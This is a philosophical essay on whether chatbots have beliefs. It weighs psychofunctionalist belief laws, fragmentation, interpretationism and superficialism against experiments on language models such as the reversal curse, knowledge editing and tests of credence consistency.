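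A system could be inferentially promiscuous without following any of the six laws. A simple database program might store sentences, derive their consequences, and delete a sentence whenever a better source contradicted it. It would feel no discomfort at the contradiction and would never grow surer of anything through repetition. If promiscuity were enough for belief, the program would believe whatever it stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make the weaker claim that promiscuity is essential to belief, which does not commit them to this conclusion.

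Drawing conclusions from a claim isn't enough to show that someone believes it, because people also draw conclusions from things they only suppose. Ana can suppose that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and conclude that the Spanish parliament meets there, but she won't buy a ticket to Barcelona to see it. If she believed that Barcelona was the capital, her conclusion would join her other beliefs and affect what she does. A test for belief therefore has to check both whether a system can draw conclusions and what it does with them.

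### A number nobody noticed

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that unconscious inference is automatic and depends on the form of a person's thoughts. Their evidence comes from Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), who in *Deduction without awareness* showed students sentences about numbers on an imaginary blackboard. Each trial had three steps:

1. A sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" appeared for two and a half seconds, and the student had to remember it.
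2. A number flashed up for 50 milliseconds between two strings of random characters, which made it very hard to see.
3. A second number appeared, and the student pressed a button to say whether it was odd or even.

If the hidden number was 3 and the student automatically inferred that there was an 8, she should have been quicker to judge an 8. The researchers compared these trials with others in which the sentence and the final number were the same but the hidden number was unrelated, such as 5. The table shows results from the 41 students who remembered the sentences well enough:

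| Sentence | Hidden number | Number judged | Compared with an unrelated hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a 3 then there is an 8 | 3 | 8 | 21 milliseconds faster |
| If there is a 3 then there is an 8 | 8 | 3 | 10 milliseconds faster |
| If there is not a 3 then there is an 8 | 3 | 8 | 12 milliseconds faster |
| There is a 3 or there is an 8 | 3 | 8 | 16 milliseconds slower |
| There is not a 3 or there is an 8 | 3 | 8 | 10 milliseconds slower |

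Only the first difference was statistically reliable (p = 0.008). It involves modus ponens (if p then q; p; therefore q). A mere association between 3 and 8 should have produced a similar effect in the other rows, so the word "if" and the order of the numbers apparently mattered.

None of these students reported seeing the hidden number, but some may have glimpsed it. In a later experiment, Reverberi and colleagues asked 43 students to name the number, and they were right 21 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Among the 18 students who did no better than chance, the modus ponens effect was still 14 milliseconds. That supports unconscious inference, though in this small group the effect wasn't clearly larger than the average for the other sentences (p = 0.056). Psychologists have failed to replicate a related finding from 2012, that people can do addition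 without awareness. Addition is a different inference from modus ponens, but the failure is a good reason to repeat the blackboard experiment with more people.

Even if the result is right, it covers very little of what "promiscuity" suggests. The last row of the table is also a valid argument, but it had no such effect. Neither did sentences like "Every 3 is together with an 8", which are closer in form to the argument about tigers. People can draw these conclusions when they think about them, which is all that inferential promiscuity requires, but the experiment doesn't show that beliefs in general combine automatically.

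The students also may not have believed the sentences. They only had to remember them, and the blackboard was imaginary. A Spinozan would say that they believed each sentence on reading it. If they didn't, the experiment suggests that people automatically draw conclusions from sentences they are merely holding in mind, in which case we can't use automatic inference to distinguish belief from other attitudes.

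### Nassau Street

The philosopher David Lewis once discovered that he had three beliefs about Princeton that couldn't all be true: that Nassau Street and a nearby railroad were parallel, that one ran north–south, and that the other ran east–west. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use his example to introduce two models of how people store beliefs.

On the web-of-belief model, all of a person's beliefs belong to one connected system, so a change to any of them can affect the rest. This makes Lewis's mistake puzzling. He believed that a street and a railroad were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis didn't come to believe everything, and he didn't notice the contradiction for some time.

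A defender of the web can say that Lewis never made this inference because nobody has time to compare every belief with every other. Fragmentation offers a more specific explanation, on which people store beliefs in separate groups and can change a belief in one group without changing logically related beliefs in another. One group might have guided Lewis when he walked along the street, and another when he took the train. The same belief may also be stored in several groups, so a person could correct one copy and leave another in place.

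Fragmentation limits promiscuity, however. If any belief could freely combine with any other relevant one, Lewis's three beliefs would have combined long before he noticed that they conflicted. The two ideas are compatible only if promiscuity means that beliefs can combine once something brings them to mind together. This weaker requirement will matter for chatbots.

### Two beliefs or a description of the problem

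Fragmentation lets a representationalist explain conflicting behaviour by conflicting beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider a person who sincerely says that white people are not superior to black people but crosses the street to avoid someone of another race. On their view, he has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one. He uses the first in speech and conscious planning, while the second affects less deliberate behaviour. They give a similar account of a driver who reads an email about a closed bridge but heads for it anyway. He has stored the information but doesn't retrieve it until he is nearly there.

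Philosophers can accept fragmentation without accepting representationalism. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recommends fragmented models for all cases in which people can use information they have for some purposes but not others. Egan adds that much remains to be worked out, including how to construct such models and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if beliefs aren't stored representations, it is unclear what the fragments are fragments of. To them, such fragmentation sounds like a restatement of the behaviour that needed explaining.

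Critics of fragmentation make the same complaint about fragments in general. If our only reason for saying that the driver has two fragments is that he read the email and forgot about it, we have just redescribed his mistake. Talking about storage doesn't solve this problem, because a theorist can always invent another store after the fact. The theory has to predict something, such as which situations will bring a belief to mind, or what happens when two conflicting beliefs come to mind together.

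For the man who crosses the street, it also has to show that the second state is a belief. He might instead have a learned fear that makes him move away without thinking anything about race. One test is whether the state takes part in inference. If he reads a stranger's application, learns that the stranger is black, and then doubts his references and expects him to be late, the state is combining with new information, as a belief would. If it only makes him tense when somebody walks towards him, fear is the simpler explanation.

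### How far a new fact spreads in a model

Researchers can test inferential promiscuity more cleanly in a language model than in a person, because they can control which facts the model learns. The best-known failure is the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name it correctly named the famous child only 33 per cent of the time.

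The way models are trained helps explain this. An update that makes "*Abyssal Melodies*" more probable after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" does not directly make "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is". Models could make the reverse inference when the original sentence was in the context window, and later researchers reduced the problem by training models on reversed copies of the texts. The curse is therefore better seen as a result of how training stores facts in the weights than as a permanent limit on what language models can infer.

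Two-step inference shows a similar pattern. Suppose one training text says that Marta is married to Luis and another says that Luis was born in Cádiz. Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of invented facts like these, then asked questions like "Where was Marta's husband born?" The models failed when they had to answer immediately, but usually succeeded when they could write out their reasoning. They could sometimes answer immediately if they had learned one of the two facts in their original training.

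Writing "Marta's husband is Luis" puts the first fact into the context window, where the model can use it to find the second. This is something like a person bringing two beliefs to mind together. Lewis, too, could have found his mistake by writing down his three beliefs. But the similarity doesn't show that models store facts in separate groups. The weights might hold both facts in the same place, and a single pass through the network might be too short to look up one and then the other.

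Some methods edit a fact in a language model by directly changing a small number of its weights. Roi Cohen and colleagues reported in 2023 that these methods often changed the fact without changing what followed from it. For example, a model edited to output Barcelona as the capital of Spain should also change its answer about which city the Spanish prime minister works in. Stating the new fact in the context window worked better than the editing methods they tested.

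Slocum and colleagues had more success with thousands of varied documents, probably because variety gives a model practice at using a claim in different ways. But if the documents about the false baking temperature had discussed the cost of running ovens, for example, a model would need little inference to use that temperature in a bakery's budget. A strict test of inference would use consequences that do not appear in the training texts.

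### Saying one thing and betting another

Models can also be inconsistent about probability. Researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions about probability as passages for a model to complete, so that the model had to use the odds without being asked to state them. Models did well on the original questions, but the probabilities they gave to possible next words were often far from the correct ones. Irrelevant details, such as the results of earlier independent events, affected these probabilities.

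A model might correctly say that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but give "tails" a probability of 0.8 when it continues a story in which the coin has just landed heads five times. The model might have two conflicting views about coins, or it might have learned that something interesting usually happens after five heads in a row in a story. A novelist could continue the story in the same way without any false beliefs about coins, so the completion is weak evidence of what the model would rely on when making a decision.

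A probe's results can also conflict with a model's answers. *Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model isn't necessarily "lying" when a probe is more accurate than the model's answers. In many cases, the probe did better mainly because its confidence was better calibrated on uncertain questions. In others, the probe did better on some questions and the model's answers on others, and combining the two improved accuracy. This second pattern looks more like fragmentation, because the model contains information that its answers don't use. But researchers trained the probe to find that information, and the model may have no way of using it.

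Decisions are a better test. Smolin and Wilder asked models to make the same choice in several forms, one of which was a bet. Suppose a bet pays r points if an event happens and costs one point if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of the event. The bet is worth taking if:

p × r − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1 / (r + 1)

If r is 2, a model should accept the bet whenever it gives the event a probability above 33 per cent. The researchers also told models to act above 33 per cent, or told them that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three instructions should lead to the same decisions. When the choice was called a bet, weaker models often acted only at higher probabilities. The wording made little difference to the strongest models.

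A model that calls an event 60 per cent likely and then refuses a bet on it seems to have two opinions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it may have only one and be bad at turning it into numbers and choices. Even the weaker models' decisions increased and decreased with a single inferred degree of belief, though the scale differed for each form of the question. Reluctance to gamble could also explain some refusals, as it would in a person.

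They also tried describing each case with two hidden numbers. If a model had one credence for answering questions and another for making decisions, this version should have predicted its behaviour better, but they detected no improvement. This is good evidence against fragmentation in these particular tasks. It is weaker evidence about what is stored in the weights, because the details of each case were in the prompt, where the model could use all of them at once.

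### A test for people and models

Some inconsistent systems have two conflicting beliefs, and some have none. The difference can't depend on whether the system is human, or the test would assume the answer. It is fairer to ask the same questions about each of the conflicting answers:

- **Is it stable?** The system should give the same answer when irrelevant details change, such as the wording of the question.
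- **Does the system reason from it?** The answer should combine with other information to produce new conclusions, and the system should act on these without treating them as part of a game or an argument.
- **Can we predict when it will appear?** The topic or task should tell us in advance which of the two answers we will get.

Lewis easily passes on all three questions. He would have given the same direction for Nassau Street however he was asked, he could have used it to plan a walk, and one could have predicted which direction he had in mind from whether he was thinking about the street or the railroad. A man who says "north" and "east" at random when asked about a street he has never visited fails on the first question, because he doesn't answer consistently. He has no belief about the street's direction, rather than two inconsistent beliefs.

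Here is how three imaginary chatbots might do, after training on texts that call Barcelona the capital of Spain. The numbers are invented:

| | Says "Barcelona" in a quiz | Sends visitors to the capital to Barcelona | What follows from its quiz answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 97% | 4% | It also puts the parliament and the embassies in Barcelona | Two conflicting beliefs |
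| Second chatbot | 52%, depending on the wording | 49%, depending on the wording | Nothing consistent | No settled belief |
| Third chatbot | 97% | 4% | Nothing: it still puts the parliament and the embassies in Madrid | Belief in Madrid, and a memorised sentence |

A schoolboy could be in the third chatbot's position if he had memorized a wrong answer for a test and never thought about what it meant. An experimenter who asked only the quiz question, or looked only at the first two columns, would confuse the first chatbot with the third.

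Varied answers, as in the second row, don't always show a lack of belief. A model whose credence in rain is 0.6 may say "yes" in six runs out of ten and still have a stable degree of belief. An experimenter should ask for probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers, and check whether rewording the question changes them.

The first row also needs care, because a chatbot's quiz answers might come from one character and its travel advice from another, in which case neither character would be inconsistent. The experimenter could ask both questions in one conversation, without changing the chatbot's instructions, and then point out the conflict. If the chatbot corrects one answer and keeps to the correction in later tasks, that suggests a single believer who held both beliefs and has now compared them. But she shouldn't require this, since people often keep inconsistent beliefs even after someone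 points them out.

Tian and Rizoiu's models gave the false answer nearly every time they were asked directly, but that answer had much less effect on which card they played. On this test, these results don't settle whether the models had conflicting beliefs or had only learned what to say. To find out, someone would have to ask the models what would follow if the false answers were true, using consequences that their training texts never mentioned.

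## Must a believer have the human profile?

The sceptic's first premise is that a state is a belief only if it has the human belief profile, or enough of it. If this premise is false, a chatbot could break most of the laws in the profile and still believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Block objected to requirements of this kind in *Troubles with Functionalism*. He thought psychofunctionalism was "chauvinist", meaning that it wrongly excludes creatures that have minds. In his example, humans and Martians trade, read each other's novels and study each other's science. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species have very different underlying mental processes. Perhaps humans remember many facts, while Martians remember few and work out the rest each time. Block thinks it would be absurd to conclude that Martians don't believe their own scientific results. Martian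 psychofunctionalists would have just as much reason to conclude the same about humans.

### Visitors who feel nothing

Imagine visitors who reason and act as we do but feel nothing when someone contradicts them. One of them, an engineer, puts up a sign saying that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. When a colleague shows her a mistake in her calculation, she checks the figures, finds that the limit is 30 tonnes and changes the sign. She makes no excuses and thinks no worse of her colleague.

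She breaks the two laws about discomfort, yet she seems, if anything, better at believing than most of us. If a believer has to follow those laws, then she never believed that the bridge could carry 40 tonnes, and it is hard to explain why she put up the first sign.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes aliens who have industry and art but nothing like our emotions, moods or bodily sensations. We would need new concepts to describe much of their psychology, but Shevlin doubts we could make sense of what they did without at least a rough notion of belief and desire.

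Intuitions about imaginary visitors are weak evidence against a scientific theory, since people once found it obvious that whales were fish. But reclassifying whales let biologists explain more, and a psychofunctionalist who denies that the engineer has beliefs needs to show a similar benefit.

### Infants, monkeys and a man called Elliot

Some real creatures may also lack part of the profile. Infants a few months old look longer at a scene if a toy that should be behind a screen seems to have vanished. Many developmental psychologists conclude that the infant expected the toy to be there, though others doubt that such an expectation is a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that most dissonance protects a person's self-image. If so, young infants presumably feel little of it, because they have no self-image to protect. A toddler may not have much of a self-image either, yet if she looks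 for her shoes under the bed, she seems to believe that they are there.

Monkeys may have more of the profile than one would expect. In 2007, Louisa Egan and colleagues reported that capuchin monkeys and four-year-old children who had chosen between two equally attractive items later tended to avoid the one they had rejected. Chen and Risen's objection to Brehm's experiment applies here too. Suppose a monkey picks a red sweet over a blue one, and the experimenter then offers the blue one against a green one. Only three orders of preference fit the first choice:

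- red, blue, green
- red, green, blue
- green, red, blue

The monkey prefers green to blue in two of the three orders, so if the orders are equally likely, it should reject blue again two thirds of the time even without dissonance. In 2010, Egan and colleagues reported a similar effect when the monkeys and children chose without seeing the items, which avoids the problem. If that result is right, part of the profile isn't peculiar to humans. But a monkey that watches someone put a grape in a box and then opens the box seems to believe the grape is inside, whether or not it comes to like rejected sweets less.

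The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost much of his capacity for emotion after surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he often made terrible practical decisions and talked about the disasters in his life without apparent distress. Damasio wasn't testing for dissonance, so Elliot may still have felt some, but nobody would need to test for it before accepting that Elliot believed he'd had surgery.

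### What a psychofunctionalist can reply

Elliot's case is the easiest of these to answer. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis discussed a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects. He counted it as pain because the madman is in the state that normally plays the role of pain in humans. A psychofunctionalist can likewise say that Elliot is in the state that normally follows the laws of belief in humans. This reply might also cover infants, but it doesn't help with chatbots or with the visitors, whose whole population lacks the discomfort.

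A psychofunctionalist can argue that belief is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Chemists learned what water is by studying samples from rivers and wells, and a clear liquid with a different composition isn't water, even if it looks the same. Psychologists should likewise learn what belief is by studying the clearest cases, which are human, and the visitors' state might turn out not to be belief.

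But the result depends on which samples one studies. In Shevlin's example, vertebrates' eyes detect light with one type of cell, while many invertebrates' eyes use another type that has the opposite electrical response. A biologist who had studied only vertebrates might conclude that vision requires the first type, which would imply that flies can't see. Studying humans is the right way to learn how human belief works, but learning what belief is in general requires a wider sample. Deciding at the start whether that sample includes the visitors would assume the answer.

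Another reply is that the profile is a cluster, so a believer needs to follow enough of the laws but not all of them. The visitors follow four of the six, all but the two about discomfort, so whether they have beliefs depends on whether four is enough. A minimum of three would raise another problem, because one believer could follow only the first three laws and another only the last three, and they would have no laws in common.

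Biologists also group things by clusters of features. No single feature makes a bird a robin, but robins' features occur together because robins share ancestors and interbreed. If one mechanism produced all the laws of belief, that would be a similar reason to treat them as a cluster, but the evidence from people suggests that more than one does. Dissonance seems to depend largely on self-image, and the effect of repetition depends largely on how easily people process a statement.

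Finally, a psychofunctionalist can say that the visitors have a related state, which does most of what belief does but isn't belief. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, calls such a state "schmelief". If Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan schmelieves it, neither would like a pair for their birthday, so you'll want a word for what they share. You'll also need that word for new acquaintances whose internal workings you don't know. Schwitzgebel thinks this more useful concept is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief".

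The argument works well for everyday language but less well for science. "Weed" is a useful word for gardeners, yet botanists don't treat weeds as a natural kind. Psychologists might similarly find laws that hold for human belief but none that hold for the wider category. But people who ask whether chatbots believe things mostly want to know what to expect from them, and for that they need the wider category.

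### Essential features and quirks

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the underlying difficulty the "specificity problem", using discomfort as one example. If a theory of belief includes too much detail about humans, it implies that a creature without our discomfort can't believe anything. If it includes too little, a chess computer may count as a believer. They add that a feature can be present in every human case of a mental state without being part of what that state is. All natural human hearts are made of muscle, for example, but a metal pump can do a heart's job.

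One way to separate essential features from quirks is to imagine removing each one. A visitor who checked every claim before accepting it would violate the law about automatic acceptance, but she could still act on the claims she accepted. If her confidence changed only when she received new evidence, she would violate the laws about time and repetition, and we would probably consider that a virtue. If she could recall everything equally quickly, she would violate the law about accessibility. She still seems to believe things in each of these cases.

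Inferential promiscuity is different, because if a visitor said "Madrid" but could draw no conclusions from it, we would suspect that she had only memorised a sentence. We would have a similar suspicion if her answer had no influence on her actions or if no evidence could change it.

A psychofunctionalist who requires the six laws excludes the visitors for lacking what look like human quirks, two of which may come from our concern to think well of ourselves. If she requires only inference, action and some response to evidence, the visitors count as believers, but her definition is then much like the one Lewis took from common sense. She could still use experiments to fill in details, such as how fragmented a believer's mind can be, but a lack of dissonance would no longer be enough reason to deny that chatbots have beliefs.

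### Judging by the surface

Schwitzgebel calls his form of dispositionalism "superficialism" because the tendencies it counts toward belief, including tendencies to have certain experiences, are comparatively superficial. He imagines a creature whose inner workings are as unlike ours as possible, but which recoils at an advertisement for plaid dungarees and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He finds it natural to say that the creature believes plaid dungarees are hideous. On his view, a creature with a brain just like ours but none of these tendencies wouldn't have that belief.

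Experience makes his verdict on chatbots less generous than it might seem. If a chatbot has no conscious experiences, it is at best one of his in-between cases. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", pronounced like "belief" by anyone who forgets the asterisk, for a believer's pattern of tendencies without the experiences. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it does the following:

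- It consistently says so when asked, and often when the fact is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies the claim or its obvious consequences, or claims not to know.
- It combines the claim with its other beliefs* to reach new conclusions.
- It remains fairly stable in all this unless it meets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel thinks language models may meet these conditions for common knowledge but don't meet them in general. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed iron as one place to the right and cobalt as two, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models are probably more consistent, so his verdict on particular subjects may be out of date, but his conditions apply to any model.

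He expects people to forget the asterisk. If a robot nurse goes to the drawer where it left the pills, finds them gone and asks where they are, people will naturally say that it believed they were in the drawer. A psychofunctionalist can accept this prediction about how people will talk while insisting that they will be using "believed" loosely.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Interpretationists don't require a believer to have experiences. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, defend a version on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* applies the same idea to an agent in Smallville whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, and these conversations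 would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

A critic could reply that people can always invent beliefs to fit what a system has already done. Smolin and Wilder reduced this risk by inferring a degree of belief, z, from some of a model's 16 answers about a case, then using z to predict answers they had held back. In one case, a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure might have kidney disease.

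With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any pattern of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only simple relationships, in which a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, such as "screen him if the probability is at least 20 per cent", they used:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))]

P is the probability that the model decides to act. The number α measures a general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Suppose, with invented values, that α is 0, β is 3 and τ is 0.20. The formula then gives:

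| Inferred degree of belief (z) | Probability of screening the patient (P) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 83% |

A perfectly consistent model would have a very large β and switch from never screening to always screening at 0.20. The more capable models came closer to this.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas from one set of cases and tested them on others. They predicted the models' decisions from their answers about probability, and vice versa. For highly capable models, one inferred number explained between 60 and 90 per cent of the variation in the answers they were predicting. The results were much worse for weaker models, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that it may not be useful to describe early language models as having beliefs.

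They also made the test harder by using the model's responses to thresholds and costs to predict its responses to a kind of request the formulas had never covered, such as bets. In another version, they learned the formulas from two subjects, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and applied them to the third, forecasts about experiments. For the best models, the predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, so the result is hard to dismiss as an explanation fitted to known answers.

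The agreement among the model's 16 answers is strong evidence for belief if interpretationism is true. But all 16 answers concern the same patient, so they could agree because the model works out each one afresh from the same facts. A simple medical calculator could also pass this test. It might calculate a risk from the patient's age and blood pressure, report that risk when asked, and recommend screening whenever the risk is above a given threshold. One number would then predict its answers perfectly. An interpretationist could accept that the calculator has a few very limited beliefs, or could require a wider range of abilities. Block would call the first option liberalism. The second seems reasonable, but Smolin and Wilder's measure doesn't include that requirement.

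Chalmers avoids part of this dispute with the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. The calculator and the chatbot can then both have quasi-beliefs, which leaves open what else belief requires.

### Four criteria for an inner state

The calculator at least has an internal state that represents the risk. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something more general in a language model, an internal mark of truth that the model uses in deciding what to write. They accept that people can have beliefs without anyone finding such a mark, but they think the case of language models is different, because models' behaviour gives us less to go on and researchers can see every number inside them. They propose four criteria:

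- **Accuracy:** the state should mostly mark true claims as true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the state should respect logic and not depend on wording. If the model marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read the state in the same way for every subject, from cities to plants.
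- **Use:** the state should affect what the model writes. If researchers make the model represent "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain.

The better a state meets each criterion, the more like a belief it is. The visitors' states could meet all four, since none involves discomfort, repetition or the passage of time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time. Their criteria therefore concern a state at one moment, whereas Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's laws mostly concern how a state changes. A chatbot could do well on either set while failing the other.

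The evidence they discuss is mixed. In earlier work, they tested a probe that had identified true statements with over 80 per cent accuracy on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. This shows that the probe was faulty but leaves open whether the model had beliefs. They also cite signs that models represent the truth of affirmative and negated statements differently, which is weak evidence against uniformity. But the uniformity criterion partly reflects what is convenient for researchers, and it is hard to see why a model would lack beliefs just because they were difficult to read.

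### Aiming at the truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish belief from other representations by what counts as a mistake. I make no mistake if I imagine that I'm the head chef at a French restaurant even though I'm not, but if I believe it, my belief is defective, however much it helps my confidence in the kitchen.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth is not the standard for a base model's internal states. Training adjusts these states to predict text, so a false representation works as it should if it helps with prediction. Fine-tuning can change this if the people rating the answers reward truthfulness. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might also change it, as might training on texts selected for being true. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, while fine-tuned ones may well have them.

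A base model learns to predict internet text, which is full of contradictions, so its training doesn't push it towards coherence. But if a model's states are supposed to be true, they should also be consistent, because contradictory states can't all be true. Unstable answers alone therefore don't show whether a chatbot is irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or not subject to standards of rationality at all, like a toaster.

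Two companies could happen to produce models with exactly the same weights, one by rewarding truth and the other by rewarding whatever sounded convincing. The models would give the same answers for the same internal reasons, yet this account has the odd consequence that only the first would have beliefs. Some philosophers accept that history matters in this way, but a functionalist can't. The two kinds of reward are also hard to tell apart in practice, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, because raters can reward only what they think is true.

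### Belief by degrees

Shevlin suggests we stop looking for a sharp line. Chatbots might be "minimal cognitive agents", with something like beliefs and desires and perhaps little else. Each state would have a position on several scales, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states and how much emotion it involves.

Human beliefs already vary in these ways. People often care deeply about their religious beliefs, but they form and drop beliefs about where they left their glasses without any fuss. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often without asking who did it or where the real person is. Shevlin cites Andy Egan's suggestion that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination.

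On this proposal, a chatbot's state could be very belief-like in how it combines with other states and much less so in how long it lasts. A chess computer's states would rank lower because they are useful only for chess. This fits the uneven evidence about chatbots better than a yes-or-no answer does. But if we already know that a model reasons well from a claim and loses it when the conversation ends, calling its state "partly a belief" adds nothing unless it helps us predict something else.

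### Copying the whole profile

The opposite worry is that the profile is too easy to satisfy. A future chatbot might follow all six laws because it learned from billions of sentences written by people who follow them. A critic could say that it merely imitates believers.

In 1981, Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place within a certain time. It answers as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up replies its programmers stored. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations. A simple interpretationist would have to say that the machine has beliefs, but a psychofunctionalist can deny it, because none of the machine's states grows stronger or combines with others as beliefs do. Requiring the right inner states therefore has an advantage, even if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have chosen the wrong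 ones.

A real model isn't a list of stored replies, so the critic needs another argument. She might say that training on human text fully explains the chatbot's behaviour, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that she must also show that the two explanations compete and that the one without beliefs is better. Often the explanations don't compete, because a model might learn to reason by learning to predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Grzankowski and colleagues find the critic's argument more convincing for reports of conscious experience, which a model could plausibly learn to write from people's descriptions alone.

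Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can't use the critic's argument, because their laws cover how a believer acquires each belief, not how the believer came to follow those laws. On their theory, copying counts against a chatbot having beliefs only if the copying is shallow, with no inner state behind the words.

Shevlin adds that pretence normally requires a performer with a mind. An actor who plays a man refusing to believe bad news must track what the character knows and what the other actors have said. If a chatbot plays a stubborn believer equally well, something in it must track these things too. This gives some reason to credit it with simple beliefs about the conversation, but not with the beliefs it performs.

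Hofweber and colleagues can support the critic in one case. If a base model copied the whole human profile only to predict text, truth still wouldn't be the standard for its states, so on their view those states wouldn't be beliefs.

### What would change each side's mind

Each position makes a claim about chatbots that evidence could overturn, and also faces possible objections to its account of belief:

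| Position | What should change its verdict on chatbots | What should count against its account of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Psychofunctionalism, with the full profile | A model has a state that follows the laws and isn't just copying people's words | Many ordinary human beliefs break the laws and otherwise work normally |
| Schwitzgebel's superficialism | Models give stable answers and draw consistent conclusions on most subjects, or turn out to be conscious | Cognitive scientists find the particular structure that each belief consists in |
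| Interpretationism | No reasonable set of beliefs and desires predicts what models do in new situations | A system is easy to predict as a believer but clearly has no beliefs |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria | Careful searches find no internal state that comes close to meeting all four | States that meet the criteria don't help anyone to explain or predict what models do |
| Hofweber and colleagues' standard of truth | Fine-tuning turns out to reward convincing answers whether or not they are true | Two identical systems shouldn't differ in belief because of their histories |
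| Shevlin's graded belief | Human beliefs and models' states have nothing scientifically useful in common | Degrees of belief-likeness predict nothing beyond the abilities used to assign them |

An experiment on people would help with the first row. Suppose a safe drug temporarily blocked the discomfort of being contradicted. If people who took it still drew conclusions from their beliefs, acted on them and revised them when they saw good evidence, a psychofunctionalist should stop treating discomfort as essential to belief. If all of this broke down, she would have good reason to think human belief depends on discomfort, but she would still have to explain why the visitors couldn't have beliefs without it.
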